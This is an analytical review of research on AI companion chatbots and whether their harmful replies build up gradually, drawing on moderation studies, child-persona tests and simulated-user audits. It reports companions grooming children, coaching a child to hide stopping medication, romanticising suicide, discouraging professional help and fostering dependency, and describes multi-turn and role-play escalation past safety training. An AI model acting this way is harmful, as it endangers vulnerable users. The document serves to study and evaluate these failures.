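The interviewees were aged 20 to 47, and all but two had used Character.AI. They often picked a character to suit their mood; one called a character "a mirror to my feelings". They thought the chats were private and the characters were unlikely to refuse, so they found it easier to start sexual or hostile scenes that they would have avoided with a person.

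Deng and colleagues use these accounts to distinguish deliberate boundary testing from unwanted boundary crossing. Their evidence for unwanted crossing comes from the user whose characters became too suggestive and a newcomer who hadn't known what to expect from a character. The newcomer said the character's behaviour felt "out of place" and made him uncomfortable. The researchers attribute such cases to a mismatch between the user's expectations and the character they had chosen. Some of these cases may therefore not be gradual escalation, since the character may not have changed.

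In the main study, 102 participants chatted with characters for seven days and then stopped for seven. On each chat day, the tasks took about ten minutes, and participants rated their mood when they logged in, after five minutes of chat, and after ten. The chats contained 17,305 turns, or about 170 per person and 24 per person per chat day.

Before starting, participants filled in questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety, and a clustering program sorted them into four groups by their scores. The table, calculated from Deng and colleagues' published counts, gives the share of each group's turns that the moderation service flagged.

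| Group | People | Turns | Any flag | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy: low scores on all three | 57 | 9,211 | 24.2% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Anxiety-dominant: mainly socially anxious | 12 | 2,421 | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Mild distress: lonely and anxious, moderately depressed | 10 | 1,661 | 11.2% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
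| Comorbid risk: high scores on all three | 23 | 4,012 | 8.8% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The healthy group had by far the most flagged content, which suggests that most flags fell on people enjoying violent stories rather than on signs of danger. Of the 2,912 flagged turns, 97% were for violence or harassment, and the examples that Deng and colleagues print are mostly play. In the violence example, a participant describes a gory victory in battle while Sukuna, a villain from a Japanese comic, cheers them on. In the harassment example, a participant laughs at Spider-Man's phrase "fat cats". This example stayed in the harassment count even after the researchers checked the flags by hand.

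The self-harm example is harder to dismiss. A participant from the comorbid risk group asked Walter White, the drug-making chemistry teacher of the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The character said he would choose death and called it going out on his own terms. The answer suits the character, and a fan of the series might well ask the question, but so might someone facing prison or thinking about suicide. Deng and colleagues worry that the system could not reliably tell these cases apart, and the exchange supports their concern because neither message shows which one this was.

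Sexual content was rare, with only 23 flagged turns in the whole study, whereas romantic or intimate role-play is common in the donated Character.AI sessions described earlier. Some of the gap arises because plenty of romance is too mild for a moderation service to flag, and some because GPT-4.1 usually turned down explicit requests while staying in character. Participants had also agreed to let a university keep their chats, which would discourage many people from writing anything sexual.

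Flagging would have missed a conversation that turned dangerous in harmless-looking words. Sewell Setzer's last messages about coming home, for example, might not have been flagged.

### Mood and depression

Average mood rose during the day's chat in all four groups, although the rise in the anxiety-dominant group could have been due to chance. Mood was only weakly related to whether the content was flagged. Some participants' mood fell after a character refused an explicit request, including one whose rating dropped from 5 to 3. A company that used mood ratings to find harmful conversations would probably learn more about refusals than about harm.

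Depression scores in the mild distress and comorbid risk groups fell over the fortnight. Deng and colleagues say that the mild distress group got significantly worse again after it stopped using the companions, but their test result doesn't support this. They report Z = 1.05 with p = 0.040, but a Z of 1.05 corresponds to a p of about 0.29, so in a group of ten people the change could easily be due to chance.

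The improvement is uncertain as well. People who start with high depression scores tend to score closer to average later whatever they do, and the study had no comparison group without a companion.

### Whether flags follow a build-up

Deng and colleagues also recorded where in each day's chat the first and last flags fell. On average, the first flag came 13 to 46% of the way through and the last 51 to 93%, depending on the group and the day. They infer that flagged content tends to "emerge after relational buildup" and often persists into the later part of the chat. If this were right, it would be the best evidence from real conversations that harmful content arrives gradually.

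However, flags scattered at random would give similar numbers. If a day's chat contains *k* flags at random points, they divide it into *k* + 1 stretches. No stretch is more likely to be long than any other, so each has an expected length of 1/(*k* + 1) of the chat. The first flag is therefore expected 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through, and the last *k*/(*k* + 1) of the way through.

If flagged turns were placed at random in a day's chat, the first and last would fall, on average, 33% and 67% of the way through with two flags, 25% and 75% with three, and 14% and 86% with six. All of these are within the reported ranges. Random placement also fits the distance between the first and last flag, which Deng and colleagues found was generally 30 to 60% of the day's chat. The expected distance is 33% for two flags, 50% for three and 60% for four, and participants averaged about four flagged turns a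 day.

The flags were probably not random, since a fight scene is likely to produce several in a row. But the average positions of the first and last flags can't distinguish a build-up from chance. A better test would be to shuffle the turns within each day's chat many times and check whether the first flag came later in the real order than in the shuffled ones. It would be simpler still to report the flag rate for the first turn, the second turn and so on.

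Zeng and colleagues made a simple version of that comparison with 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a site for trying out and comparing general chatbots. The moderation labels flagged 4.03% of users' opening messages and 3.25% of their later ones. Insults and threats, however, became more common as the session went on. These conversations averaged only about two turns, and many of the users were there to test the models, so the rates don't apply to companions. But some kinds of content can evidently become more common during a conversation while others become less common, and Deng and colleagues' positions combine all kinds.

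Flagged violence and harassment also became less common over the week, which does not fit well with the idea that growing closer to a character leads to more flagged content. Violence fell from about 11.6% of turns on the first day to 8.8% on the seventh, and harassment fell from about 8.0% to 3.8%. Both declines were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Hate, self-harm and sexual content each stayed below 0.5%, with no clear trend. Participants may have tested the characters' limits in the first few days and then lost interest.

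Still, the decline is weak evidence against gradual escalation. A flag records that a turn fell into a category but not how severe it was, so a person whose violent scenes became fewer but crueller would appear to improve. The average over 102 people could also fall while a few people's conversations got steadily worse.

Participants' use was also light and brief. Each sent and received a total of about 340 messages in a week, whereas Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged more than 5,000 with Sarai in three weeks. For good ethical reasons, Deng and colleagues excluded people with serious mental health conditions, psychiatric treatment or earlier diagnoses. The comorbid risk group had high questionnaire scores, but these exclusions kept out the people who might have been in the most danger.

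Deng and colleagues also measured how much of each day's chat fell between the first and last flag. In the healthy group, this share stayed fairly steady at 40 to 50%. It varied more in the other groups, and among the anxiety-dominant participants it fell from over 60% on the first day to 5% on the last. The researchers suggest from this that the healthy users were probably testing boundaries, while the vulnerable users were probably experiencing unwanted boundary crossings.

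A simpler explanation is that the anxiety-dominant group was small. Its 12 people had about 21 flagged turns a day between them, and an average based on so little data will fluctuate. In any case, timing can't show whether someone wanted what they got. A researcher would have to ask the participants, or read the logs for signs that they objected.

### Longer chat histories

The 4,664 Character.AI sessions that Zhang and colleagues collected may be the records best suited to measuring gradual escalation. They contain 464,687 messages, or about 100 per session, which is twice the length of a day's chat in the Australian study. Among the conversations in which users disclosed the most about themselves, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

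The researchers wanted to know what people talked about, so they had a language model summarise each session and then sorted the summaries by topic. Summaries can show that a session contained dark role-play, but they don't reliably show whether it began that way. Reading each session's messages in order could show this, as well as whether the user or the AI took each step.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, looked at the order of messages. They classified messages in which users were distressed, asked for help or expressed a strong belief, and estimated how likely the chatbot was to give each kind of reply. Some of the conversations came from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, with memory carried over between sessions. As the weeks passed, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within,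 such as from a user's feelings about themselves, the model also became more likely to set a boundary or suggest outside help and less likely to challenge what the user said.

This result is mixed for escalation. A chatbot that asks fewer questions is less likely to notice that a story has become personal, but referring people to outside help more often is useful. GPT-4.1 had only a minimal instruction and no companion persona here, so a character like Maren might well behave differently.

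The same researchers also had 553 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users, but they kept only 145. They dropped the very short ones and any role-play disconnected from the user's real identity. Those exclusions are sensible in a study of real distress, but they remove many of the conversations in which a story could have escalated. Role-play is also hard to separate from the user's real identity. Setzer's chats with Daenerys, for example, were set in a fantasy world but were also about whether he wanted to live.

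*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is based on the chat logs of 19 users, provided by people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically or by their families. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot had often encouraged or helped to create. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot frequently acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. These logs are good evidence that a user and a chatbot can build up a harmful belief between them. But they are as selective as the court cases, and a delusion about the real world is different from a role-play that both sides began as fiction.

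Access to real conversations is still the main obstacle to studying them. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that wants to find the right moment to intervene when a relationship with a chatbot is becoming harmful. Because most conversations are private, the team is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and developing simulated conversations in which one AI system plays the user and another plays the chatbot.

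## Tests with people and programs posing as users

Unlike researchers who work from screenshots and donated chats, a tester who poses as a user can choose how a conversation starts, keep every message and hold nearly the same conversation with several chatbots. But a person looking for failures, or a program told to cause them, will probably find more than someone who only wants company.

### Adults posing as children

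ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes a test of Character.AI that the campaign group ran with Heat Initiative in 2025. Adult researchers opened accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15 and picked 50 widely used characters that might appeal to them. The researchers talked to each character for 15 minutes and made the child's age clear in the first five. They then talked for 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 characters that had introduced ideas the researchers hadn't raised.

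In about 50 hours the researchers logged 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes on average. Some came within minutes of the start. The researchers classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to the child or others, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech.

Each of these interactions is a single reply that a researcher judged harmful. The categories are broad, ranging from excessive praise and requests for more time together to an adult character's sexual approach to a child. The researchers also sometimes raised a sensitive subject to see how the character would respond. The total is good evidence that a child could easily encounter harmful replies on Character.AI in 2025, but it doesn't measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

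Some of the conversations escalated in small steps. In one, 13-year-old "Emma" tells a character based on Rey from *Star Wars* that she takes medication for depression. Rey says Emma is very young to be taking it and asks whether she has ever tried skipping it. Rey then suggests that Emma stop, and coaches her on hiding this from her parents. Emma asks for none of this in the published summary, so Rey appears to have led the escalation.

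In another, a teacher character offered a 12-year-old a one-on-one lesson, then asked her to keep a secret, and then confessed romantic feelings for her. The researcher playing the girl also escalated the role-play by professing a crush and offering to change schools. Character.AI's filter blocked a message only when the character tried to begin a sexual scene.

Other characters among the 50, such as "Enticed Stepsister" and "ISFP boyfriend", needed less escalation because their creators had evidently meant them to be affectionate or romantic from the start. When such a character flirts with a child, the failure is in giving the child's account access to it at all.

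### What fast failures mean for slow drift

*Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025) describes a similar test in which researchers from the non-profit Common Sense Media and Stanford posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. One researcher, playing a girl, told her companion that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods. The companion called the trip an adventure. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who worked on the study, thought harmful behaviour appeared so quickly that it must come from how these systems are designed to please users.

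If she is right, harm often doesn't require a long build-up. What the girl had just told the companion was enough for it to recognise a possible emergency. Gradual escalation would then explain only some of the harm to users, because some would occur anyway when a chatbot responds badly to plain signs of trouble.

But a short conversation can still contain many turns. Participants in the Australian study by Deng and colleagues completed about 24 turns in roughly ten minutes. At that pace, a 15-minute chat with a Character.AI persona would contain about 36 turns, more than any of the main simulated tests below allowed. A character could therefore escalate in small steps and still become harmful within 15 minutes. ParentsTogether Action has published its transcripts, so someone could find out whether this happened by recording the turn at which each harmful reply came and what led up to it.

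### Companion apps and a user in crisis

Testing chatbots with people is slow and expensive, so most researchers now use a simulated user, which is a language model told to play a particular kind of user. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used one to test how chatbots treat people who are considering suicide. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

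The researchers wrote six personas, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. Google's Gemma 3 played the personas from these descriptions in 20-turn conversations with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants, all through the interfaces that the public uses. Each version of each persona had ten conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 960.

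OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then assessed the transcripts for how serious the user's risk was at each turn and whether the chatbot had recognised it. It also checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours ("red flags") and seven protective ones. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five red flags and the average number of flags at each stage, which is calculated from the published averages for each behaviour.

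| System | Five or more flags | Average flags: suicidal thoughts | Average flags: planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.1 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
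| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The companion apps did far worse than most of the general assistants, but Grok did about as badly, so a chatbot can evidently be dangerous here without being sold as a companion. A friendly or professional persona did not protect users, since the "Therapist" had the highest share of conversations with five or more flags.

Liao, Lim and colleagues pay special attention to three behaviours: presenting suicide as peaceful or admirable, encouraging or helping with a plan, and giving information about methods. At least one appeared in 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations with a user who had a plan (70.8%), and all three appeared in about 58 of them. From the earlier stage to the later one, the three behaviours together rose from about 0.5 to 4.6 instances per conversation. (The paper's text puts the rise at 3.63, but its table gives about 4.1.)

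The test used separate conversations for suicidal thoughts and planning, so no simulated user moved from one stage to the other. The increase looks like escalation, but it can't show whether an app would help someone move from suicidal thoughts to planning. Part of the increase also follows from the definitions, because a chatbot can hardly encourage a specific plan before the user has one. The researchers add that GPT-5.4 may have been more sensitive to explicit talk of suicide.

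Still, Gemini and GPT-5.5 received fewer flags when the user had a plan, so the increase wasn't inevitable. The number of times companion apps discouraged professional help or claimed to replace it also rose, from 2.0 per conversation to 5.8, and a chatbot can do that at either stage. On Character.AI, the share of conversations in which the chatbot fully recognised the danger fell from 62–88%, depending on the character, to 17–28%.

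In one conversation the widow told Replika that she was about to end her life. Replika, which had earlier praised her for thinking of death as going "home", replied as though wishing her a restful evening. Sewell Setzer had also used the word "home", but here the app replied warmly even though the widow had made her meaning plain.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours and mostly agreed with them. They did not check GPT-5.4's labels against the transcripts, so the counts depend on one model's labelling. The gaps between the systems are probably too large for labelling errors to reverse the overall pattern, but differences of a few flags may mean little.

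In an earlier test, described in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had nine simulated users talk to the live Replika app. The simulated users had conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and each made neutral small talk before starting difficult scenarios of up to 15 turns. The researchers classed 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% in scenarios where users with an eating disorder talked about making up for what they had eaten.

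Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity or care and almost never disapproval. This fits the widow's conversation and suggests how a persona could escalate without becoming hostile. If a companion responds to every disclosure with interest, the user gets no sign that anything has changed.

### How concern rises with the turn number

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest turn-by-turn record. The test, SIM-VAIL, is named after "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", the paper's term for conversations in which support that would help most people worsens a particular user's illness. For example, enthusiasm is usually welcome, but it can make a manic person's plans more grandiose.

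Three psychiatrists on the team wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and fear of abandonment. The intents were to have a belief confirmed, get permission for something risky, be reassured, grow close to the chatbot, play down symptoms, or treat suffering as admirable. The simulated users could not ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

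Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It talked to each of nine chatbots three times per profile, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns, with a median of eight. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations, and Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn separately. The main measure, "concerning behavior", runs from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Concern rose with the turn number. It rose fastest for users with mania or psychosis, and when users wanted closeness or praise for an extreme state. A clustering program then sorted the conversations into four types:

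- In **low-risk** conversations, the score hardly moved.
- In **gradual escalation**, it climbed over several turns.
- In **early escalation**, it jumped soon after the first turn and stayed high.
- In **recovery**, it rose and then fell.

Gradual escalation was therefore one pattern among several. The types are best treated as convenient descriptions of a continuous range, because the boundaries between them are blurry. The usual measure of cluster separation was only 0.32, where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means the clusters overlap.

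Sonnet 4.5 scored each message and reply without seeing the conversation before them. This makes the rise in scores in later exchanges more convincing, because what came earlier could not have influenced the judge. But such a judge would also miss a reply that is dangerous only in context. It would probably have given a low score to Maren telling the soldier that he already knows how to finish it.

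The chatbots differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for whole conversations, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, but this comparison rests on few models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models clearly improved on their older ones, while xAI's got worse. The two Gemini models were both from the 2.5 generation, so they are a less clear case.

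Claude Sonnet 4.5's turn-by-turn scores may be biased in its favor, since it also played the users and scored the turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models scored their own replies about 0.9 points lower than other judges did. They write that their main analyses avoided having models judge their own replies, which is true of the scores for whole conversations but not of Claude's turn-by-turn scores. When GPT-5 played the users and scored the turns instead, Claude's average rose to 1.9, which is still low.

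### Replacing one reply

Scores could rise because the simulated user presses harder each time, rather than because the chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. To test this, Weilnhammer and colleagues took about 500 of the conversations and found the first reply in each that scored 7 or more. They then had the same chatbot and simulated user continue from that point twice, once with the original reply and once with a version that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten to calm things down.

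The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the branch with the rewritten message. The difference remained detectable over the next five turns, averaging 0.41 points, and did not fade significantly. This is the best evidence so far that a bad reply makes later bad replies more likely. This fits how companion apps work, since the model receives its own earlier messages each time it writes a new one.

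The effect is small, though, on a scale from 1 to 10. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply and had the chatbot answer again. This changed the answer much more (t = −38.3, compared with −9.3 for the effect of the rewritten reply on the next one). A chatbot's next reply seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and less on its own past replies.

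Even that smaller effect may come through the user's messages, because the simulated user wrote a new message after a calmer reply, and that message may have been calmer too. To separate the two influences, a researcher would have to keep the user's next message the same and change only the earlier reply.

### What the stopping rule does to the curve

A SIM-VAIL conversation could end before the tenth turn if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Ending early saves money but can make concern appear to grow when it hasn't.

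Suppose that every reply has a 20% chance of scoring 8 and otherwise scores 2. If each conversation stops at its first 8, it ends on its highest score and so will seem to have escalated. If the researcher then fills in the missing turns by repeating the last score, the average rises from 3.2 at turn 1 to about 7.4 at turn 10, although later replies were no more likely to be risky than early ones.

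Weilnhammer and colleagues filled in the missing turns like this to sort conversations into the four types. Leaving those turns out can have the opposite effect and lower the plain average at later turns, because chatbots that fail easily drop out early and the safer ones remain.

The researchers checked this by continuing 766 conversations to turn 10. The average score for a whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of conversations stayed in the same type. So most chatbots that had failed did not recover as the conversation continued, and repeating the last score was a fair guess for the later turns. The types held up fairly well, but it is less clear how much of the upward slope would remain if every conversation had run to ten turns from the start.

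The number 766 is surprising because it means that at most 44 of the 810 conversations reached turn 10 unaided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in 90 and hardly ever failed, so at least 46 of its conversations must have stopped early for some other reason, perhaps because the simulated user gave up.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), a team in China, avoided early stopping in *CompanionSafe* by fixing the length of each conversation in advance. They wrote 1,300 situations, each with a user, a companion persona suited to that user and a scenario. Ten models played the companions in separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations had an unsafe reply, compared with 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven.

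This is good evidence that a single-message test misses most failures. It doesn't show that replies became riskier as the conversations went on, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, about 51% of the seven-turn conversations would have contained at least one unsafe reply, far more than the 28.1% observed.

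The researchers also report when the unsafe seven-turn conversations first went wrong. The table turns their figures into a rate for each turn.

| Turn of the first unsafe reply | Share of unsafe conversations | First failures per turn, as a share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 40.0% | 5.6% |
| 4–5 | 27.6% | 3.9% |
| 6–7 | 15.9% | 2.2% |

New failures were most common at turns 2 and 3 and then became rarer. The weakest models and the most difficult scenarios may have produced failures first, leaving combinations that were less likely to fail. Each scenario also gave the simulated user a particular move to make, and it may have needed a turn or two to make it. Neither explanation involves a model becoming more likely to fail as the conversation goes on.

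These labels record only whether a reply was unsafe, so they could miss escalation from mild to severe harm. SIM-VAIL's ten-point scores can capture that escalation, but the stopping rule distorts them. A test with fixed-length conversations and graded scores would avoid both problems.

### Growing attachment under steady pressure

Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) added a comparison in *CoMPASS* that helps separate the user's pressure from the model's response. They measured parasocial attachment, a one-sided bond, in this case with a chatbot. Attachment alone doesn't count as gradual escalation, but the steps are similar. A user says something slightly more intimate, the model accepts it, and the next message starts from there.

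Claude Sonnet 4 played four adults who began with an ordinary request, such as help with homework or feedback on a short story. Depending on the condition, it then escalated in up to three ways: treating the chatbot as conscious, expressing affection, or handing decisions over to it. In the affection condition, the user showed special appreciation in turns 2 to 4, asked in the middle turns whether the two of them were friends, and came close to declaring love by turn 12. In the control condition, the same user kept talking without escalating.

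The 800 conversations covered eight models, with five repeats of each combination. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the attachment.

When the user escalated in all three ways, Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting that it was a conscious being rose by 0.34 points per turn, and Grok 4.1 Fast's rose by 0.29. Scores stayed flat for GPT-5.3 (which the paper labels "gpt-5"), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two Claude models' scores for affection and dependency fell slightly. By the ninth turn of one conversation, Grok was telling a user who relied on it for decisions to "come to me first".

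All of these models faced a user with the same instructions, so a chatbot does not necessarily follow a user who escalates, and a rising curve reflects the model as well as the pressure. In this study, the simulated user could stop early if the model kept refusing or had accepted everything. Refusal ended 71 of Claude Haiku's 80 conversations under pressure, while full acceptance ended 74 of Gemini 3 Flash's. The researchers filled in the missing turns in two ways, and their main conclusions held under both.

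The size of the effects is much less certain, because the judges used the scale differently. Claude gave a score of 0 to 52.4% of replies on the combined signals, and GPT-5.2 to 8.9%. Of 24 comparisons between a kind of pressure and the control condition, 22 showed a significant increase in Claude's scores and 12 in GPT-5.2's. In seven cases the judges disagreed about the direction of the change. But they ranked the eight models almost identically, so CoMPASS is better at ranking models by how much they encourage attachment than at measuring the amount for any one model.

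Singh and colleagues also note that their test covers only what a chatbot does when the user leads. It doesn't measure how often a character makes the first advance, a behavior many Replika users complained about. None of the eight models was playing a companion persona.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

The simulated users in these tests were mostly meant to provoke failures. In SIM-VAIL, the simulated user was instructed to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail. The CoMPASS user had to continue even when the chatbot urged caution, and never change its mind. For CompanionSafe, the researchers compared several models in the user's role and chose Gemini 3.8 Flash, which produced the most failures.

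Most of these conversations fall outside the definition of gradual escalation because a program was steering them toward a failure. The chatbot still receives what looks like an ordinary person slowly saying more, so the tests can show how chatbots respond to unplanned escalation, but their failure rates can't be applied to real users. Tests in which the user pursues a specific forbidden answer resemble ordinary companionship even less.

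Simulated users can be unrealistic in other ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of them with 451 real people carrying out practical tasks with a chatbot. The programs were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and rarely expressed frustration or wrote unclearly. If the same is true in companion role-play, a simulated user may go along with an advance that would make a real one write "stop" or close the app. Tests with simulated users would then overstate how far escalation led by the persona usually gets.

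Some simulators may hardly react to the chatbot's position. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had language models write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to the real users.

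The result for Claude is somewhat reassuring because Claude models played the users in both SIM-VAIL and CoMPASS. But Huang did not give the simulators a psychiatric condition or tell them to keep escalating. A model that reacts naturally by default may stop doing so when it is told not to be persuaded.

Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate individual exchanges from SIM-VAIL, and the doctors judged 80% of the user's messages broadly plausible or genuine. The doctors saw only one message and one reply at a time, so their ratings don't show whether a real person would write those messages in that order.

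The doctors agreed only moderately about which replies were concerning. The correlation between two doctors was 0.41, and between a doctor and the automated judge it was 0.49. The judge was therefore about as good a guide to one doctor's opinion as another doctor was, which reflects the difficulty of the question as much as the quality of the judge. None of the ten doctors who named a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who scored whole conversations agreed with the judge more closely (0.73), but he was also one of the researchers.

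Neither SIM-VAIL nor CoMPASS used the more direct test of sending the user's last message from a failed conversation to the same model in a new conversation. If the model gave the same bad reply there, the weakness was present from the start and the earlier messages had not created it.

### Newer models and longer conversations

Developers have since released successors to nearly all of the models tested. All nine in SIM-VAIL (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1) are out of date, as are the eight in CoMPASS, which were chosen in April 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both used in the crisis-stage test, are no longer their companies' best models. Character.AI and Replika change their models without public version numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much of what the testers saw in mid-2026 still applies.

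The newer models in CompanionSafe did better but still gave some unsafe replies. GPT-4o mini gave an unsafe reply in 16.9% of one-turn conversations and 49.8% of seven-turn ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were far lower, at 1.2% and 5.4%, but its rate was still more than four times as high in the longer conversations. A companion app might not use the newest model, because a company that serves millions of long chats has a financial reason to choose a cheaper one.

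None of these tests lasted as long as the real cases. Jaswant Singh Chail talked to Sarai for three weeks and Setzer used Character.AI for about ten months, while SIM-VAIL's conversations had a median of eight turns. Singh and colleagues tried one conversation of 36 turns with an older Grok model. By the end, the model was calling the user "my beloved" and supporting the user's decision to live entirely for the chatbot. A test that stopped at turn 12 would have missed that reply, though a single run can't show what usually happens.

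## Why checks on single messages miss a gradual change

A message-level filter would have no reason to flag the words "my beloved", which a romantic character might use in its first reply. They were worrying in that test because the simulated user had by then decided to live for the chatbot. The usual explanation of why safety training misses such changes too has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety training mostly uses examples in which one message contains the whole harmful request.
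2. A model judges each new message in the light of the conversation so far.
3. Role-play supplies both a fictional excuse for harmful content and a precedent for more of it.
4. Each step adds little to the one before.
5. The model therefore continues to a point that it would have refused if the user had asked for it at the start.

### What safety training covers

Public datasets mostly support the first premise. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several datasets that developers use to make models that take in both images and text safer. The largest, SPA-VL, has 100,788 examples, all of them single-turn. The three earlier multi-turn datasets in the comparison average four turns, while the donated Character.AI sessions described above average about 50.

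Training can reward a model for a whole conversation. Hu and colleagues trained a model against an attacker that adapted to its replies, and based the reward on both the average score of those replies and the lowest score. If nine replies score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the average is still 0.9. Giving the lowest score half the weight cuts the reward to 0.45, so the model can't make up for one harmful reply with nine good ones. A small open model's safety score rose from about 25 to 65 out of 100 on multi-turn tests and reached 88 on single-turn tests.

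Public datasets don't show how the leading companies train their models, and the first premise is weaker for those models. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge over a conversation. In difficult long conversations, its safe-response performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also responds more safely in severe cases where the danger comes from the context.

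So leading developers no longer train only on single messages. But the May update covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not unwanted sexual role-play or a character that becomes controlling. A companion app may also run on a different company's model.

Newer models still do worse over whole conversations. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, with margins of error for the conversation tests. The model was tested on its own and on claude.ai, where a standing instruction tells it how to handle sensitive subjects.

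| Subject | Single messages, model alone | Conversations, model alone | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.7% | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The columns measure slightly different things. A single message passes if the reply does no harm, but a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. The simulated users in the conversations also followed tactics that Anthropic's experts had written.

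The results for the model alone are probably a better indication of how a companion app behaves, because the company that builds the app writes its own standing instruction, much of which describes the character. Anthropic recommends that these developers add comparable protections, but they may not do so.

### How earlier turns affect the next reply

The second premise follows partly from how chatbots work, because the model receives the earlier turns along with the new message. That alone doesn't show that the earlier turns make the model less safe. In SIM-VAIL, replacing one bad reply made the later ones somewhat better. Researchers have also looked for the influence of earlier turns by taking measurements inside models.

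Anthropic described another test in a December 2025 post on user well-being, in which newer Claude models continued real conversations from the middle. The conversations were about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, and older Claude models had handled some of them badly. Anthropic expected the test to be difficult because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

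Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of these conversations, which it took over partway through, and in 56% of separate conversations that it handled from the start. The figures were 73% and 78% for Sonnet 4.5, and 91% and 86% for Opus 4.5. The two sets contained different conversations, so small gaps mean little. But Opus 4.1 did much worse when it took over partway through, while Opus 4.5 did about as well either way.

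A long history can do harm, but it can also give a model evidence of danger that the last message lacks. In Maren's conversation, that evidence includes the earlier messages about Daniel and the empty office. Better training can teach a model to treat such messages as a warning instead of a pattern to continue.

### Fiction as excuse and precedent

Fiction often justifies writing something unpleasant. Villains threaten people, so a model that refused to write threats would be useless for most adventure stories. But the same justification can lead a model to accept too much. Anthropic's reviewers found Fable 5.1 slightly more willing than its predecessor to play an extremist when someone presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5 when users framed requests as fiction or role-play.

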